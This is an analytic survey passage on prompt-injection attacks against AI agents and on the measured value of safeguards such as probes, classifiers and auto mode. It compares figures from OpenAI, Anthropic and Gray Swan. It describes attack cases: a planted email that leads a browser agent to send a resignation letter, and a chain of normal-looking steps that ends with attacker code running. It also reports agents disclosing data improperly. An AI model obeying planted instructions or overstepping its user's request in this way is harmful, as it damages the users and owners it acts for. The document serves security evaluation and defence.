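In December 2025, OpenAI described its own search for attacks on the Atlas browser agent. It trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, much as it later did with GPT-Red. The attacker tested each attack text on a simulation of the browser agent, which returned everything the agent did, including the reasoning that OpenAI hides from outside users. This gives OpenAI an advantage over outside attackers. OpenAI says the attacker found strategies that its human testers had not, and that it could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply.

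OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks that still worked and released the new version to all Atlas users. It also used records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and the safety instructions around the model. Google describes a similar effort for Gemini in its office products, where specialised teams simulate attacks to find new ones before outsiders do.

The Atlas announcement gives no success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much safer the browser became. OpenAI's advice to users suggests it expects some attacks to get through. It recommends keeping the agent logged out of websites where the task allows, reading confirmation requests carefully, and avoiding broad requests such as telling the agent to review the mailbox and do whatever is needed. The last recommendation is consistent with AutoDojo's results, where attacks worked far more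 often when the user had left the choice of action to a document.

### Results with and without outer safeguards

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much protection the software around a model adds. In its November 2025 browser tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the safeguards from the browser extension's first release, and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Three other Claude models showed the same pattern. The original safeguards had therefore added very little protection, which a test of the finished product alone would not have shown. Anthropic had improved both the classifiers that detect injections and what happens after a detection, and the results don't separate the effects of these two changes.

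VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attack attempts succeeded without safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic's later tests of this kind used 14 scenarios, and these percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so the safeguards probably protected three scenarios.

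The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives results for three settings. Anthropic's *probes* inspect tool results before the model acts on them. *Auto mode* adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The table covers the models with extended reasoning on.

| Model and setting | Added safeguard | Successful attempts, without and with | Scenarios broken, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
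| Opus 4.8, coding | Probes | 7.03%, 2.09% | 23 and 15 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding | Probes | 0.56%, 0.18% | 13 and 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, graphical interface | Probes | 7.14%, 5.11% | 7 and 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | Probes | 0.54%, 0.25% | 1 and 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Auto mode | 31.5%, 0.08% | 81 and 1 of 129 |
| Opus 5, browser | Auto mode | 3.70%, 0% | 11 and 0 of 129 |

The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in the first two settings and ten in the browser. Some accounts of Opus 4.8 give its protected rate in the browser as 0.5%, or about six of 1,290 attempts, while the 0.08% in the Opus 5 card corresponds to one attempt. The higher figure may describe a different set of safeguards.

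Probes alone reduced successful attacks by about two-thirds in coding and did little in the graphical interface. Auto mode stopped almost all attacks in the browser. This is consistent with the argument for checking outgoing actions as well as incoming text, but it doesn't prove it, because the browser test also used different scenarios and attacks. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the probe and the classifier independently, but it reports only their combined result for the browser, so nobody can check that claim from these figures. The results also don't include a measure of how much legitimate work auto mode blocked.

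Customers never use the unprotected browser configuration, since Anthropic's Cowork product always runs with at least the probes, but its figures are still useful for comparing models. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, which is generally more capable than Opus 5, while only 0.93% succeeded against the smaller Sonnet 5. More capable models are not necessarily more resistant to attack, as the swarm study also found.

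The attacks also differed in how closely they were tailored to their targets. In coding, Anthropic tested the new models with an attacker that had practised on earlier ones. In the graphical interface, Anthropic optimised the attacks directly against the test cases. Professional testers wrote the browser attacks. Anthropic calls the browser evaluation adaptive, but it does not state whether those testers could revise their attacks against auto mode. If they could not, a result of zero is much weaker evidence of protection.

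Tests can also change between cards. According to VentureBeat, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.6 in coding within 200 attempts. A few months later, at least one attack succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. The later test was most likely harder, so the higher percentage doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's models had become much worse. VentureBeat also noted that the results for Opus 4.8 alone differ by an order of magnitude between settings.

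### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic made auto mode the default in its coding agent for most plans from August 14, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an automated check reviews each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones, and the agent then looks for another way to do what was blocked. Previously, users approved actions one by one.

The main evidence for the change was a study of human reviewers, summarised in Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's contractor recruited 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of these actions. Paid testers may have been less careful than people working on their own files, but the gap is too wide for that to explain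 all of it. The result supports the earlier worry that frequent confirmation requests lead people to click yes out of habit.

Anthropic also commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code with prompt injections in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode. Willison welcomed the result and asked for more independent confirmation. He doubted that auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package includes instructions for the agent to run a second, malicious package as an ordinary part of testing.

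Less than three weeks later, Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. According to Willison's account, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), the attack led the agent through steps that each looked normal and ended with the attacker's code running on the machine. In a few runs, the agent noticed the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command.

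The 80% and Trajectory Labs' zero are not directly comparable, for two reasons. First, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Rehberger's samples consisted of only five runs. Second, Willison accepted a reader's objection that this was not a classic prompt injection, since the model never obeyed an instruction from the attacker. It was misled about its surroundings, much as in Choi and colleagues' data injection attacks, though the result is the same for the machine's owner.

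Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a security flaw. According to Crosley, Anthropic regards auto mode as a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, which should not be expected to catch a determined attacker who chains harmless-looking steps. The actual security boundary is operating-system isolation, together with control over what the agent can send to the network. This is a much more modest claim than the test results might suggest, and companies should use it when deciding where to run a coding agent.

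### GPT-6 Astra and the trouble with comparing developers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's own GPT-Red tests, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's failure rate was about 18 times lower.

An outside benchmark showed a smaller gain. Gray Swan, which ran the public competition, tested both models on 1,810 attacks from its arena. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. OpenAI's figures are for a single attempt. If the attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, which is still only a 3.5-fold improvement. One would expect a larger gain on GPT-Red's attacks because OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red.

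The smaller GPT-5.6 models show the same problem more clearly, because the models' ranking reverses between two tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's failure rates for indirect attacks as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which makes Luna look the safest. In the Gray Swan results that Anthropic published, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 43.9% of the time against Luna, 30.4% against Terra and 20.0% against Sol. A customer who relied on OpenAI's test alone would have picked Luna, the model that did worst in Gray Swan's.

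Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% aren't directly comparable, although both come from Gray Swan tests that allow 15 attempts. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks, while OpenAI used 1,810, some of them from a later round. Sol scored 20.0% on the first set and 27.0% on the second, which suggests that the second is harder. Anthropic also tested its own models without safeguards, whereas OpenAI tested a version of Astra with them. Opus 5 may well be more resistant, but the published figures can't show by how much. Google's swarm result for Gemini 4 Argon isn't comparable with either figure, because that test used different attacks and no outer defences.

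OpenAI's card also covers leaks that need no planted instruction. OpenAI placed the models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. A careless agent could cause harm there, but there was always a safe way to finish the task. Sol disclosed data improperly in 14.1% of the relevant tests and Astra in 4.3%. A policy that is on by default and tells the model when to ask the user for confirmation lowered Sol's rate to 8.8%. Astra's rate was essentially unchanged at 4.5%, which was higher than its rate for any other kind of harm with the policy on. The tests were built to provoke mistakes, so they don't estimate everyday leakage, but they suggest that models trained against injections still overshare a good deal.

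### Can prompt injection be solved?

In the Atlas announcement, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams and social engineering. It reasoned that attackers will keep adapting and that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. The record of published defences that failed against adaptive attacks supports this prediction, though no measurement could confirm it. OpenAI's stated goal is therefore to make attacks harder and more expensive.

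Schneier went further in July 2026, writing that prevention is known to be "impossible in the general case" and linking to a paper in support, though he added that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. One reader objected that the paper is about jailbreaks, and that although current models may always be somewhat confused about which text to trust, a different architecture might not be. Another reader defended the impossibility claim by arguing from cryptography that two parties who share some information can always hide a message from a third, so no guardrail can recognise every hidden instruction.

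That is a good argument against perfect filters, but it doesn't show that an agent has to act on what it reads. CaMeL's strict mode stopped every data injection in Choi and colleagues' test without recognising any of them, though the agent could no longer finish most of its tasks. The practical impossibility may be narrower than Schneier's sentence implies: nobody has yet shown an agent that reads anything, does everything its user wants and can't be misled.

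The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on a result in which no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. The article notes that this result requires auto mode, and that attacks on Opus 5 alone had a success rate of 3.7%. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That is true on the Gray Swan benchmark, but Sonnet 5 did better in Anthropic's own coding and browser tests without safeguards.

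Finding no successful attacks in 129 scenarios also doesn't rule out a low rate of vulnerability. If attackers could break 2.3% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no breakable one about one time in twenty. The developer also chose the scenarios and ran the test itself. It allowed ten attempts per scenario, while an attacker on the web can try the same page on thousands of visitors. For earlier models, Anthropic had also reported a live bug bounty, in which outsiders directly attacked the latest model at the time. The bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when the card was published.
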